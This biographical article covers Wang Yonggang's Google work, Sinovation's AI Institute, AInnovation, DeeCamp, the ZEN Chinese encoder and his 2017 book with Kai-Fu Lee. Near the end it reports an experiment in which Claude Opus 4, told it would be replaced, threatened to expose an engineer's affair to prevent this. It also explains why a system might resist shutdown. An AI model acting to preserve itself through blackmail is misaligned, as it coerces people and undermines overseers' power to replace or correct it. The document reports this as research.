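# Wang Yonggang: from Google engineer to Sinovation Ventures' AI Institute

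## Peking University and ten years at Google

Wang Yonggang (王咏刚) is a Chinese software engineer who worked at Google for more than ten years and then became executive dean of the AI Institute at Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm in Beijing. Outside China, he is known mostly for 人工智能 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2017), a popular book he wrote with the firm's founder, Kai-Fu Lee. In China, he is also known for co-founding AInnovation, which sells AI systems to businesses, and for starting DeeCamp, a summer AI training camp for students.

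Lee (李开复) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who made his name in speech recognition and ran Google's China business from July 2005 to September 2009. He left to start Innovation Works, renamed Sinovation Ventures in 2016. Caixin's short biography, *李开复(Kai-fu Lee)*, reports that the firm has made more than 400 investments and manages about 20 billion yuan. Lee later founded the AI company 01.AI, and as of August 2026 he was its chief executive and still Sinovation's chairman, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026).

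The only public information about Wang's education is that he graduated from Peking University. This appears in the Chinese profile on Sinovation Ventures' website and in the firm's English profile, neither of which gives a department, degree or year. An MIT web page on Chinese entrepreneurs lists a conversation with "Dr. Yonggang Wang" of Sinovation. The "Dr." is probably a courtesy or a slip, because Sinovation's own profiles don't mention a doctorate, and a firm that sells its technical expertise to investors would have good reason to include one.

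His Google years are slightly better documented. The Chinese profile lists two titles, staff engineer (主任工程师) and senior technical manager, while the English one lists only the first. A staff engineer at Google ranks one step above a senior engineer and usually guides a team's technical work, with or without managing its people. Read literally, the Chinese profile says he held these two posts for more than ten years, but that period probably covers his whole time at the company, with the titles coming later, because the earliest dated record of him there shows him working under close supervision.

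That trace is *Google 工程师二三事* ("A few things about Google engineers"), a comic post on Google's China blog dated 23 May 2006 and signed "王咏刚, Google engineer". Wang (2006) calls Lee the boss of "our engineering institute" and describes a dinner with Lee's own boss, who has come to Beijing with several senior technical people. The post ends with Wang's tech lead telling him to stop raving and get back to his programming. This is probably the same Wang, since the name, employer, period and link to Lee all fit, though the name is common and nothing in the post refers to his later career.

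If the identification is correct, Wang was at Google by May 2006. He was probably in Lee's Beijing group, in which case he joined no earlier than the second half of 2005.

### The products on his list

Sinovation says Wang "participated in or was responsible for" (参与或负责) five Google products: desktop search, the Google Pinyin input method, product search, the Knowledge Graph and the homepage Doodles. He could have led any one of these projects, or only helped on it for a few months.

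Google released its desktop search program in October 2004. It searched a user's own computer and returned the emails, documents and visited web pages that contained a given word. The program used an inverted index, a table that maps each word to the files where it occurs, so that a search looks up one entry instead of reading the whole disk. Building such a table is routine on a server, but on a home computer in 2004 the program had to read dozens of file formats, notice whenever a file changed, and work in idle moments to avoid noticeably slowing the machine. The first release came about nine months before Lee joined Google, so if Wang came in through Lee's group, he worked on later versions.

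### How pinyin input works

Google Pinyin, a program for typing Chinese on an ordinary keyboard, followed in April 2007. It is the one of the five products whose central problem is easiest to explain briefly.

Pinyin is the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters. China made it the official romanization in 1958, after three years of work by the linguist Zhou Youguang and his team, according to RADII's *Google Honors Pinyin Inventor Zhou Youguang with a Doodle*. A typist enters the sound of a word and the program offers the characters. People leave out the tones when they type, and without tones Mandarin has only about 400 syllables for several thousand characters, so the program has to guess at every keystroke which characters the typist means.

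The textbook method has three steps, though Google's own code may have differed in detail.

1. The program splits the typed letters into legal syllables, in every way that works.
2. For each split it looks up the words in its dictionary with that pronunciation.
3. A language model, meaning a table of how likely each word is given the words before it, scores every resulting sequence, and the program puts the likeliest one at the top of its list.

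The letters "xian" can be one syllable, *xian*, which gives 先 ("first") and many other characters, or two, *xi* and *an*, which gives 西安, the city of Xi'an. Correct spelling separates the city's two syllables with an apostrophe, but hardly anybody types it. Suppose that at the start of a sentence 先 has a probability of 0.004 and 西安 a probability of 0.001 (the probabilities here are invented for illustration). The program then offers 先 first and 西安 further down, and a typist who wanted the city has to pick it from the list.

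With more letters the guess gets better, because the model can use context. Suppose the typist enters "quxian" in one go. *Qu* can be 去 ("go to"), and people often go to Xi'an. They rarely follow "go to" directly with "first". But *quxian* is also a word in its own right, 曲线 ("curve"). The simplest useful model, a bigram model, looks back only one word. It multiplies the probability of the first word by the probability of the second word given the first:

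| Reading | Syllables | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 去 + 西安, "go to Xi'an" | qu, xi, an | 0.005 × 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 曲线, "curve" | qu, xian | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| 去 + 先, "go to" + "first" | qu, xian | 0.005 × 0.0005 | 0.0000025 |

"Go to Xi'an" scores highest, at 2.5 times the score of "curve" and 40 times that of the third reading. It uses a different split from the other two, so the program cannot settle the syllables before choosing the characters. It has to keep all the splits and compare their scores. The scores change if the word already on the screen is 画 ("draw"). Suppose 曲线 ("curve") follows 画 one time in a hundred, and 去 ("go") follows it one time in two thousand. "Curve" now scores 0.01 and "go to Xi'an" scores 0.0005 × 0.02, or 0.00001, so "curve" wins by a thousand to one.

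The probabilities in a real model come from counting. If a large body of text contains 去 10,000 times, and 西安 comes next in 200 of those cases, the estimated probability that 西安 follows 去 is 200 / 10,000 = 0.02. A search company that already crawls the Chinese web has plenty of text to count. Storage is harder, because a dictionary of 100,000 words allows ten billion ordered pairs, far too many for a home computer of 2007. Most of those pairs never appear in any text, so developers usually store only the frequent ones and use the frequency of the single word, scaled down, for the rest.

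Speed is the other difficulty. Ten syllables with twenty candidate characters each allow 20¹⁰ sequences, about ten trillion, which is too many for any program to score between two keystrokes. But a bigram model uses only the previous word, so when two partial sentences end in the same word at the same place, whatever follows affects their scores equally, and the program can discard the lower-scoring one. Working left to right, it compares twenty candidates with twenty predecessors at each of nine steps, a total of 3,600 small calculations. This method is the Viterbi algorithm, which speech recognition also uses.

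The same calculation can also be drawn as a graph. Each candidate word is a point linked to the words that could come next, and the length of each link is minus the logarithm of its probability, so likelier links are shorter. In base 10, the link from 去 to 西安 has length 1.7 and the link from 去 to 先 has length 3.3. Adding lengths replaces multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sentence is the shortest path from one end of the graph to the other.

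The first joke in the 2006 post is about shortest paths. Wang has forgotten how to find one in a complicated directed graph, a network whose links each run one way only. A colleague tells him that clever people use the textbook algorithm, while stupid people build the network out of string and pull the two end points apart until the shortest path goes taut. The pair then spend two weeks writing a physics simulation of the string. The trick works for a network whose links run both ways, but it fails on a directed one, including the left-to-right network of a pinyin program, because string can't restrict a link to one direction. The post predates the launch of Google Pinyin by eleven months and doesn't mention it, so the joke isn't evidence of what Wang was working on at the time.

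### Product search, the Knowledge Graph and Doodles

Product search was the oldest of the five. Google launched it in December 2002 as Froogle, renamed it Google Product Search in 2007 and later turned it into Google Shopping. It gathered offers from online shops so buyers could compare prices. Shops might describe the same camera in different words, leave out the model number or bundle it with a case, so the system had to work out which offers were for the same product. It also had to keep prices current, because an old price could mislead buyers.

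The Knowledge Graph, launched in May 2012, extended that matching problem from goods to everything else. This database of people, places, things and the relations between them supplies the box of facts beside Google's search results. Search Engine Watch's *Google’s Singhal Reflects on the Top Search Milestones Since 2004* (2014) reported that Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, put it among the company's proudest search launches since its 2004 stock market listing. Ordinary search matches strings of letters, and a string can stand for many things. A system like the Knowledge Graph must decide whether two records with the same name describe one person or two, using other details they share, such as an employer, a date or a colleague. A wrong merger gives one person another's birthday, job and books. Linking the 王咏刚 of the 2006 blog to the one at Sinovation is a small case of the same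 problem.

Lee left Google in 2009, and in March 2010 the company stopped running its search engine from mainland China and redirected users there to Hong Kong. Wang must have stayed through both events, since he worked on the Knowledge Graph, a 2012 product.

The last item on the list is the Doodles, the drawings that replace Google's logo on special days. According to Google (2018), the founders put up the first one in 1998, before the company was formally incorporated, as a kind of out-of-office message when they went on vacation. Doodles were static pictures for years, until engineers joined the illustrators. One of those engineers, Kristopher Hom, began adding animation and interaction in 2009. He sees Doodles partly as a chance to show off new browser technology (Computer History Museum, *Kris Hom*). Much of that technology was known as HTML5, a version of the web's page format that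 let a browser play animation, sound and games without extra software.

An interactive Doodle is a small video game that has to load quickly on one of the busiest pages in the world and run on both old and new browsers. According to Google's *Discover how Doodles are made*, most Doodles stay up for only 24 to 48 hours, and the games go through extra rounds of building and testing before release. The short run leaves little time to fix bugs once a game is live. Sinovation lists HTML5 animation and game engines among Wang's areas of expertise, alongside knowledge graphs and distributed systems. Animation and game engines are unusual skills for a venture capital firm to advertise, which suggests he did some of the Doodle programming himself. There is no record of which Doodles he worked on.

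### The move to Sinovation

Neither of Sinovation's profiles gives a date or reason for Wang's move from Google. He joined Google in late 2005 or early 2006 and spent ten years there, so he is unlikely to have left before late 2015 or early 2016. The AI Institute opened in September 2016, according to Sinovation Ventures, and Caixin also dates its founding to that autumn. His book with Lee came out in May 2017. He therefore most likely moved in 2016, though the months on either side are possible. He had moved by 8 April 2019 at the latest, when *DeeCamp joins AI recruitment drive*, a China Daily report (Cheng, 2019), quoted him as executive director of the institute.

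The obvious guess is that Wang joined Sinovation because of Lee, though no statement from either man supports this. Wang had worked under Lee in Beijing a decade earlier, and Lee was setting up an engineering unit inside the investment firm just as Wang's ten years at Google ended.

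## Running Sinovation's AI Institute, and later posts

Like other venture capital firms, Sinovation raises money from outside investors, buys minority stakes in young companies founded by others, and profits when those companies list or sell. Most such firms employ few engineers, but since September 2016 Sinovation has had its own engineering unit, the AI Institute (人工智能工程院), with Lee as president and Wang as executive dean.

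Sinovation Ventures describes the institute as a bridge between AI science and its applications, with five jobs: building AI technology that many projects can reuse, training young engineers, starting companies, doing research with good commercial prospects, and helping large companies adopt AI. The last job includes engineering as well as advice. Jeremy Chau, who joined Google in 2000 as employee number 103, is the institute's senior vice president. According to Sinovation Ventures, he supplies custom AI systems to the firm's partners, including some of its portfolio companies.

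The institute starts companies by a method Sinovation calls "venture building" (塔尖孵化). The firm picks the idea itself, whereas an ordinary incubator takes in founders who already have one. Its staff choose a technical trend, look for industries that could use it, find out what problems those industries have, and then design a product and write a prototype. Meanwhile, the firm matches up co-founders and helps hire the first team. The project becomes a separate company only after these steps, one to two years after it began, according to Sinovation Ventures.

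Building a company appeals to investors because they can hold a large share from the start, instead of buying into a promising start-up at a price that rival funds have helped bid up. But they have to pay engineers for a year or two without knowing whether the product will sell.

### Wang's titles

Wang's Chinese title is 执行院长. 执行 means "executive", and a 院长 heads an organisation whose name ends in 院, such as a college, hospital or research institute. English has no single word for 院长, so English versions of his title vary. Sinovation Ventures' English profile, *Yonggang Wang*, uses "dean". China Daily called him "executive director" in August 2018 and April 2019, and Sinovation's English news page used "Executive President" in June 2022. "Executive dean" is the least confusing, because Lee is the institute's president.

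Some Chinese press and event pages have also described Wang as chief technology officer (CTO) of Sinovation, the institute's parent firm. That would be a second job, and Sinovation's English team page doesn't list it.

### AInnovation

AInnovation (创新奇智) was the first company to come out of the institute's venture building. It gives 6 February 2018 as its legal founding date in its 2023 annual report, which is more reliable than the March 2018 date in some press coverage. The institute was only 17 months old then, so the company must have been one of its earliest projects. AInnovation raised more than 100 million yuan in May 2018 in a first round led by the investment firm Chengwei Capital, and raised five more rounds over the next three years.

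The company tried retail and insurance before settling on manufacturing, where it had fewer start-ups to compete with. Lee argued for traditional industry on the grounds that if AI makes a very large manufacturer even a few percent more efficient, the extra output is worth a lot of money. But factories are hard to serve because many keep poor digital records and each industry needs its own expertise. A typical job is checking products for defects by camera. A model learns to spot flaws from labelled photographs, but a well-run factory produces few flawed parts to photograph, and the people who can label them correctly are expensive. AInnovation reports that such systems often disappoint customers for these reasons, and it has researched training them with coarser labels.

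In August 2019 Lee predicted that AInnovation would reach $100 million in revenue in 2020 and go public in 2021, according to Caixin Global's *AI Startup Plans IPO at Value of at Least $1 Billion* (2019). The company's 2020 revenue was 462.3 million yuan, or about $67 million, and it went public less than a month after the end of 2021.

AInnovation listed in Hong Kong on 27 January 2022. It sold 44.74 million shares at HK$26.30 each, raising about HK$1.18 billion, and the stock closed its first day at HK$19.60, 25% below the offer price. AVCJ, a trade journal on private equity in Asia, valued the company at around HK$11 billion at that closing price. Sinovation had held 30% before the offering, and its diluted stake was still worth roughly HK$3 billion on paper.

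AInnovation's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, fell from 62.9% in 2018 to 29.1% in 2020. AVCJ attributed the fall to the company's move from pure software to software bundled with hardware, and to price cuts by competitors. Revenue kept growing, to 1.75 billion yuan in 2023, and the margin recovered slightly to 33.6%, but the company lost money every year from 2018 to 2023. The 2023 loss was 570 million yuan, about half of which came from paying staff in shares.

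### Wang's part in the company

Sinovation calls Wang a co-founder of AInnovation in his Chinese and English profiles, but its long account of the company's listing doesn't mention him. In that account, the co-founder is Xu Hui, a former vice-president of Microsoft's Greater China business whom Lee recruited as chief executive, and the chief technology officer is Zhang Fa'en, who came from Baidu's cloud division. AInnovation's 2023 annual report doesn't list Wang on the board of directors, its committees or the supervisory committee. Lee chairs the board, and Wang Hua, a Sinovation partner and no known relation, sits on it. The largest shareholder group, with 27.33%, is made up of Sinovation's companies and individuals named in the report, and Wang Yonggang isn't among them.

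"Co-founder" is still a fair title for Wang. In venture building, someone at the institute has to get the product designed and the prototype working before the outside executives arrive, and the executive dean is the obvious person to direct that work. But the evidence suggests that his part was mostly over by the time AInnovation went public, and that he never held one of its top posts. He may own shares, since a stake can be too small to appear in the main shareholder lists.

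### DeeCamp

DeeCamp, a non-profit summer camp that Sinovation has run since 2017, is better evidence of what Wang himself cared about, because he spoke for it in public. The firm's Chinese profile describes him as the camp's initiator (发起者), its English profile as the founder, and a 2022 news item as a co-founder. "Co-founder" is probably the fairest, since Lee also says "we launched" the camp.

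At the 2018 camp, 300 students split into 28 groups and had five weeks to build a working program. The projects ranged from autonomous driving to software that writes song lyrics, and eight groups won awards, according to Cheng (2018), in *Camp aims to nurture China's future AI talent*. The mentors included Lee and John Hopcroft, a Cornell computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Wang said the programs "have a distance to go before being commercialized", though the students had built them quickly and in areas at the forefront of the field.

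His larger aim was to change how universities teach. He wanted DeeCamp to become a "pilot program to nurture an AI training system for Chinese universities", so that it would benefit students beyond the 300 who attended. The camp was part of a plan by the Ministry of Education, Peking University and Sinovation to train more than 5,000 students and 500 teachers from top universities within five years. The teachers are the important part of that plan because a camp of 300 would need almost 17 summers to reach 5,000 students, while a teacher who learns to run such projects can repeat them with a new class every year.

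By April 2019 Wang was emphasizing practice more. Cheng quotes him saying the camp would use AI to "solve problems in the real world, not only for research use". That year's camp was twice the size, with about 600 students and 50 demonstration projects.

The 2022 camp was much smaller and more advanced. *DeeCamp2022 AI Training Camp and Innovation Challenge Opening Ceremony* (2022) reports that 150 students from more than ten countries met online. Of these, 55% were doctoral students and only 11% were undergraduates. The theme was AI in the life sciences, and Wang told the students that the combination of AI with computational biology, synthetic biology and drug research was moving at an "unprecedented pace". Lee said in his speech that Sinovation had been investing heavily in healthcare technology and that he hoped the camp would create a pool of talent for the field. This aim was narrower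 than Wang's 2018 hope of a model for the whole university system. Such a camp is still useful to a venture capital firm, which can watch strong students work for several weeks before anyone else can hire or fund them.

Sinovation counts seven sessions in all. At one a year from 2017, the seventh would have been in 2023.

### ZEN, a Chinese text encoder

The institute also did research, and Wang co-wrote some of it. *ZEN* (Diao, Bai and colleagues, 2019) presents a text encoder for Chinese, a program that turns each character into a list of numbers (a vector) representing its meaning in context. Other programs then use those vectors to sort documents, find names or judge whether a review is favourable. Wang is listed last of five authors, and his Sinovation email address means he is almost certainly the same person. Shizhe Diao and Jiaxin Bai, students at the Hong Kong University of Science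 and Technology, did the work during internships at Sinovation. Their co-author Tong Zhang, a professor at the same university, was also a DeeCamp mentor and the institute's scientific adviser.

ZEN extends BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden characters in a text from the rest of the text. In Chinese it works character by character, because the script puts no spaces between words. This loses information, since many characters mean little until the reader knows which word they belong to. Pinyin input has a related problem, since the letters "xian" can be one syllable or two.

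The phrase 提高速度 ("increase speed"), for example, consists of 提高 ("increase") and 速度 ("speed"), but its two middle characters also spell 高速 ("high speed"), which isn't a word in this phrase. An earlier approach used a separate program to split the text into words first, but any mistakes it made carried over into training. ZEN keeps all the candidate words, and the model learns which ones to rely on.

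1. Before training, a program counts runs of two or more characters, called n-grams, in the Chinese Wikipedia and keeps the frequent ones. With a cutoff of 15 occurrences, this gives a list of about 104,000.
2. For each training text, the program finds up to 128 n-grams from the list and records which characters each of them covers.
3. A second, smaller network gives each n-gram a vector of its own, and adjusts that vector in the light of the other n-grams in the text.
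4. At successive layers of the model, ZEN adds to each character's vector the vectors of all the n-grams that cover it.

For 提高速度, taking only the two-character runs, the record from the second step looks like this, with 1 where the n-gram covers the character:

| Character | 提高 "increase" | 高速 "high speed" | 速度 "speed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 提 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 高 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 速 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 度 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

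The new vector for 高 is therefore its own vector plus those of 提高 and 高速. In matrix form, if V holds the character vectors, U the n-gram vectors and M the table above, each layer computes V + M × U. The false word 高速 is also added, so the method relies on the third step, where the network can learn to give less weight to an n-gram that doesn't fit its neighbours. Diao and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it gave 速度 more weight than 高速 in a sentence with this phrase, and 波士顿 ("Boston") more weight than its fragment 士顿 ("ston") in another.

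During training, ZEN drops every n-gram that covers a hidden character, because the n-gram would reveal it, as 提高 would reveal a hidden 高. The finished model outputs one vector per character, as BERT does, so software written for BERT needs little change.

The team trained each version on four graphics processors, a small budget even for 2019, and compared ZEN with BERT on seven standard tasks. These are the test scores, out of 100, when both models started from Google's released Chinese BERT:

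| Task | BERT | ZEN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into words | 97.95 | 98.35 | 0.40 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 96.10 | 96.64 | 0.54 |
| Finding names | 94.78 | 95.25 | 0.47 |
| Sorting news articles by topic | 97.50 | 97.64 | 0.14 |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 94.67 | 96.08 | 1.41 |
| Matching questions with the same intent | 86.59 | 87.95 | 1.36 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 77.52 | 79.20 | 1.68 |

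ZEN scored higher on all seven tests, and did so again when the team trained both models from scratch on a tenth of the Wikipedia text. That consistency is the best evidence for the method, because some of the individual gains are small. The 1.41-point gain on the sentiment test amounts to about 14 of its roughly 1,000 documents. ZEN also scored slightly higher at matching questions than the base version of Baidu's ERNIE 2.0, which had far more training data. The margin was 0.05 points, or six or seven of about 13,000 question pairs.

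ZEN's three largest gains in points were all on tasks about whole sentences or documents. Diao and colleagues write that it helped most on the first three tasks, which label individual characters and so depend directly on word boundaries, but their figures don't support this. Word splitting does well by the share of BERT's errors removed, but ZEN removed about 20% of them there and 26% in sentiment.

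The comparison also favours ZEN because it is the larger model. *Erlangshen ZEN1 224M Chinese*, a later release of ZEN by the Chinese open-source project Fengshenbang, has 224 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about twice as many as the Chinese BERT. The n-gram vectors alone account for some 80 million. Part of the gain may therefore have come from ZEN's size. But when the team varied how many n-grams ZEN could use per text, from none to 128, the first 32 brought most of the benefit, which suggests that the n-grams themselves produced at least some of the gain.

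The paper appeared in November 2020 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. By then Yan Song, the other Sinovation author, had moved to a university in Shenzhen, and Diao and colleagues (2020) list only Wang at the firm. A follow-up by Song, Zhang, Wang and Lee, *ZEN 2.0* (2021), enlarged the model, gave each n-gram an explicit weight, hid whole n-grams instead of single characters during training, and extended the method to Arabic. Much larger models that generate text now do most of what such encoders did. Wang's contribution to either paper is unknown. Last place on an author list often goes to the head of the group, which fits his job in 2019.

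### After 2022

The June 2022 DeeCamp opening is the last firm date for Wang as the institute's head. Sinovation's English team page still listed him as dean in May 2026, and its Chinese counterpart, *人工智能工程院团队*, listed him as 执行院长 (executive dean) that July, but companies are often slow to update such pages. By 2026 the firm had also removed the institute from its website's main menu, so the unit may have become much less active.

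He has probably moved on to Mootion, which makes AI video software. ToolJunction, a directory of AI tools, lists Yonggang Wang as Mootion's founder and chief executive and Chao Tong as co-founder, and reports that the company raised $13.8 million in July 2025. A directory like this is weak evidence, and it dates the company to 2018, when Wang was busy with AInnovation and DeeCamp.

Other facts support the same conclusion, however. Sinovation lists Mootion, 3D storytelling software "by SeedV Lab", among the companies its AI Institute built. Senior people at the institute founded several others on that list: Lee founded 01.AI, the chief scientist Ming Zhou founded the language technology company Langboat, and Ji Feng, who heads the Nanjing branch, founded the investment company Baiont. It would be natural for the executive dean to have founded one too. Animation and game engines, which were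 unusual among Wang's skills at Google, are also what a 3D storytelling company needs.

Mootion has since moved closer to ordinary video generation. Version 4.0 uses Wan 2.6, Alibaba's video model, to produce short films, commercials and explainer videos, according to Mootion's *The Ultimate AI Video Generator with Alibaba Tongyi Wan (Wanx)*. Wang's Sinovation profile doesn't mention Mootion or SeedV, and neither he nor the firm has publicly confirmed that he runs the company.

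## His books and what he has said about AI

Lee and Wang published 人工智能 (*Artificial Intelligence*) in May 2017 with Cultural Development Press (文化发展出版社), a Beijing publisher. The subtitle names only Lee, and translates roughly as "Kai-Fu Lee on how AI will reshape the future of individuals, business and society". The press also treated it as Lee's book. *Shaping a smart world* (Xing, 2017), a China Daily feature, names Wang as co-author but takes all its comments from Lee. As co-author, Wang presumably agreed with most of the book's claims, but there is no record of which passages he wrote.

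The book is for people with no technical training. Its Goodreads blurb includes questions about whether readers really know what AI is and how they should plan for the AI age. The timing was good, because the book came out in the same month that AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, by three games to none. The six chapters cover what AI is, why the field had revived, whether machines will really challenge people, and then jobs, start-ups and education.

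### The five-second rule

Lee and Wang say that if a person can make the decisions a job requires within five seconds, AI will very probably take over some or all of that job. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, had proposed a stricter version of this rule in November 2016, with a one-second limit that applied to single mental tasks instead of whole jobs.

Thinking time was a sensible thing to look at in 2017. The successful AI of the day learned from large numbers of past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that people did or didn't repay. People make such judgements quickly and often, so records are plentiful. Longer work is a chain of these judgements, and errors accumulate. Suppose a program gets each five-second step right 99% of the time and can't fix its mistakes. It will finish a minute's work (12 steps) 89% of the time, but an hour's work (720 steps) less than once in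 a thousand tries.

METR, a research group in California, measures how far AI has moved along this scale. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and about nine for GPT-3 in 2020, so models passed the five-second mark around 2020. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached more than ten hours in February 2026. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

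So for office work, the rule went out of date in about three years. Lee and Wang said that quick jobs were in danger, which doesn't strictly mean that slow ones were safe. But a reader choosing a career in 2017 would naturally have concluded that they were, and might have picked programming.

For manual work the five-second rule has the opposite fault, because it measures only thinking. A hotel cleaner rarely thinks about anything for more than five seconds, yet the job needs hands that can deal with an unfamiliar room. Lee himself wrote in an essay for the news site Quartz later in 2017 that mechanical control was advancing much more slowly than AI software, and that sensors were still expensive and bulky and used a lot of power, according to Sinovation Ventures' Chinese version of the essay. He concluded that humanoid robots were not about to enter ordinary homes.

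### Half of all jobs

Lee and Wang estimated that AI would soon take over about 50% of the jobs people then held, according to Xing. They also wrote that at least half of people should find new positions working alongside machines.

The book's "near future" is vague. In May 2017, Lee told students at Columbia University that AI would turn every financial company upside down within ten years, replacing traders, bankers and accountants. If the book also meant within ten years, its forecast will almost certainly not come true by May 2027.

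The best evidence from 2026 shows a much smaller effect, concentrated among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

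The forecast probably failed because it counted jobs, while AI replaces tasks. A clerk might make ten kinds of decision, nine of them in under five seconds. An employer can automate those nine and keep the clerk for the tenth. The firm may then need one clerk where it had several, or the same number if the work becomes so cheap that customers want far more of it. The five-second rule can identify the nine decisions but not how many clerks the firm will need.

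Lee changed his wording within a year. In *We Are Here To Create*, Lee (2018) wrote of AI taking over perhaps half of "our job tasks" and giving people half their time back. This claim is easier to defend than the book's version and, in software at least, has held up much better.

The prediction about new positions is hard to test, since nobody has defined what counts as a new position. It is also more optimistic than what Lee was writing on his own. In June 2017, a month after the book appeared, he argued that AI was unlike the Industrial Revolution and the computer revolution because it would eliminate jobs without creating others to replace them. Asked whether AI would make more people unemployed, he told Xing that it inevitably would.

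### What AI could not do

One part of the book covers the limits of AI, which Xing lists as logical deduction and abstraction across different fields, imagination, aesthetic evaluation, human emotions and self-consciousness. Xing says AI "cannot possibly achieve" these things. That is stronger than the Chinese, where the heading is a question about what today's AI can't do *yet*, so the list is better read as a fair description of AI in 2017 than as a prediction.

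Of these items, deduction has aged worst. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables work similarly but involve many more products, about 2.4 billion billion for a table with 20 rows.

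The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps. Mathematicians had long suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The new proofs show that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

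A single model can now write software, translate and explain mathematics. That weakens a possible defense of the list, that the deduction here is within one field while Lee and Wang were writing about reasoning *across* fields. The defense would have been good in 2017, when AlphaGo could play Go and nothing else.

AI can also write the kind of book Lee and Wang wrote. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI* (2026) is a Chinese introduction to AI for readers who can't program, with fourteen chapters, six essays on special topics and a glossary of 110 terms. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the text and drew the diagrams on 2 September 2026, the day of the model's public release. An image model, gpt-image-2, then made the illustrations from Claude's descriptions. Zhu Yanmin, the professor who teaches the course, checked the result.

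That covers part of what the book meant by imagination, since someone has to think up the examples and pictures in a primer. It is weaker evidence of aesthetic judgement, because a person approved the illustrations after Claude decided what they should show, and a model can produce acceptable pictures without having good taste.

Emotion and self-consciousness are still in dispute, and Lee and Wang may turn out to be right about them. *Autumn Issue, 2017* (2017), a University of Hong Kong publication, quotes the fullest statement of their view. The speaker is almost certainly Lee, who had used the quotation's opening sentence in an interview that April. He says that people have self-awareness and desires, while the algorithms have "absolutely no desire to preserve their lives". Ke Jie cried when he lost to AlphaGo, and the program felt no joy at winning.

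Nobody would dispute this about AlphaGo. Today's chatbots are harder to judge, because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can describe joy fluently whether or not they feel any. Their words are therefore weak evidence of feeling, and there is no agreed test for experience that goes beyond words and behaviour.

The wish to survive can be partly tested, because it should affect what a system does. In an experiment that Anthropic published in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 read invented emails showing that a new system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It may have felt nothing. But Lee combined two claims, that AI has no feelings and that it won't act to keep itself running, and the second is no longer true of every model.

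### Lee's view of the danger in 2017

Lee's confidence about AI risk rested partly on the first of these two claims. The joint book handles the subject mainly by sorting AI into three classes. Weak AI is good at one kind of task, strong AI can do whatever a person can, and superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds. Lee and Wang took this definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They classed everything that existed in 2017 as weak AI.

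Lee made the longer argument alone, in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that the New York Times printed on 24 June 2017. He wrote that AI surpassing or controlling people was interesting to think about but not pressing, since it "may not arise for hundreds of years, if ever". He reasoned that no known path led from the best existing tools to general AI, by which he meant self-aware programs with common sense, emotions and knowledge of many domains. He compared the existing tools to a spreadsheet on steroids, because each did one thing, for a goal that people had set.

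The Chinese press made him sound more certain. In *李开复、马云所见略同* ("Kai-Fu Lee and Jack Ma think alike"), a report for the news site Huanqiu, Zhang Zhiying (2017) reported his view that such an event, if it ever came, would be centuries away. The English wording leaves a little more room for an earlier date.

A few weeks later, Sinovation Ventures quoted a blunter remark that Lee himself had made earlier. He had said that in 37 years of work in AI he had seen no engineering basis for talk of superintelligence or human extinction. He thought too much worry would make the public miss the opportunities and neglect more urgent problems. The firm quoted him in its account of two experimental Facebook chatbots, which newspapers had reported had invented their own language. Facebook's researchers explained that the programs had only drifted into ungrammatical English because nothing rewarded them for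 grammar.

This was an ordinary opinion among AI researchers in China. Zhu Yehua (2017), in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Will AI threaten humanity? Two opposed views"), presented Lee's essay alongside the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Musk had told American state governors in July 2017 that AI was the greatest threat facing civilisation and had asked for prompt regulation. Zhu also quotes Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University, who disagreed with Musk. Deng thought human-level AI was still very far off because AlphaGo's wins came from the data of tens of millions of games. Lee differed from some of these colleagues on jobs. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (no known relation to Wang Yonggang), for example, said workers were changing roles, not losing them.

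"No known path" was a reasonable summary of the field in June 2017, but a poor reason to expect centuries of delay. People usually can't see how to make an invention until shortly before someone makes it. Researchers at Google had published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models, twelve days before Lee's essay went to print. Within ten years, models had the knowledge of many domains and much of the common sense that he counted as marks of general AI. Superintelligence had not arrived by December 2026, so his prediction has not been disproved, but I would not know how to defend "hundreds of years" today.

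His other reason, that AI has no feelings or wishes, doesn't address what worries most people who study the loss of control over AI. A system working towards almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it feels no anger or ambition, because it can't finish the job once it is off.

### His alternative: wealth and work

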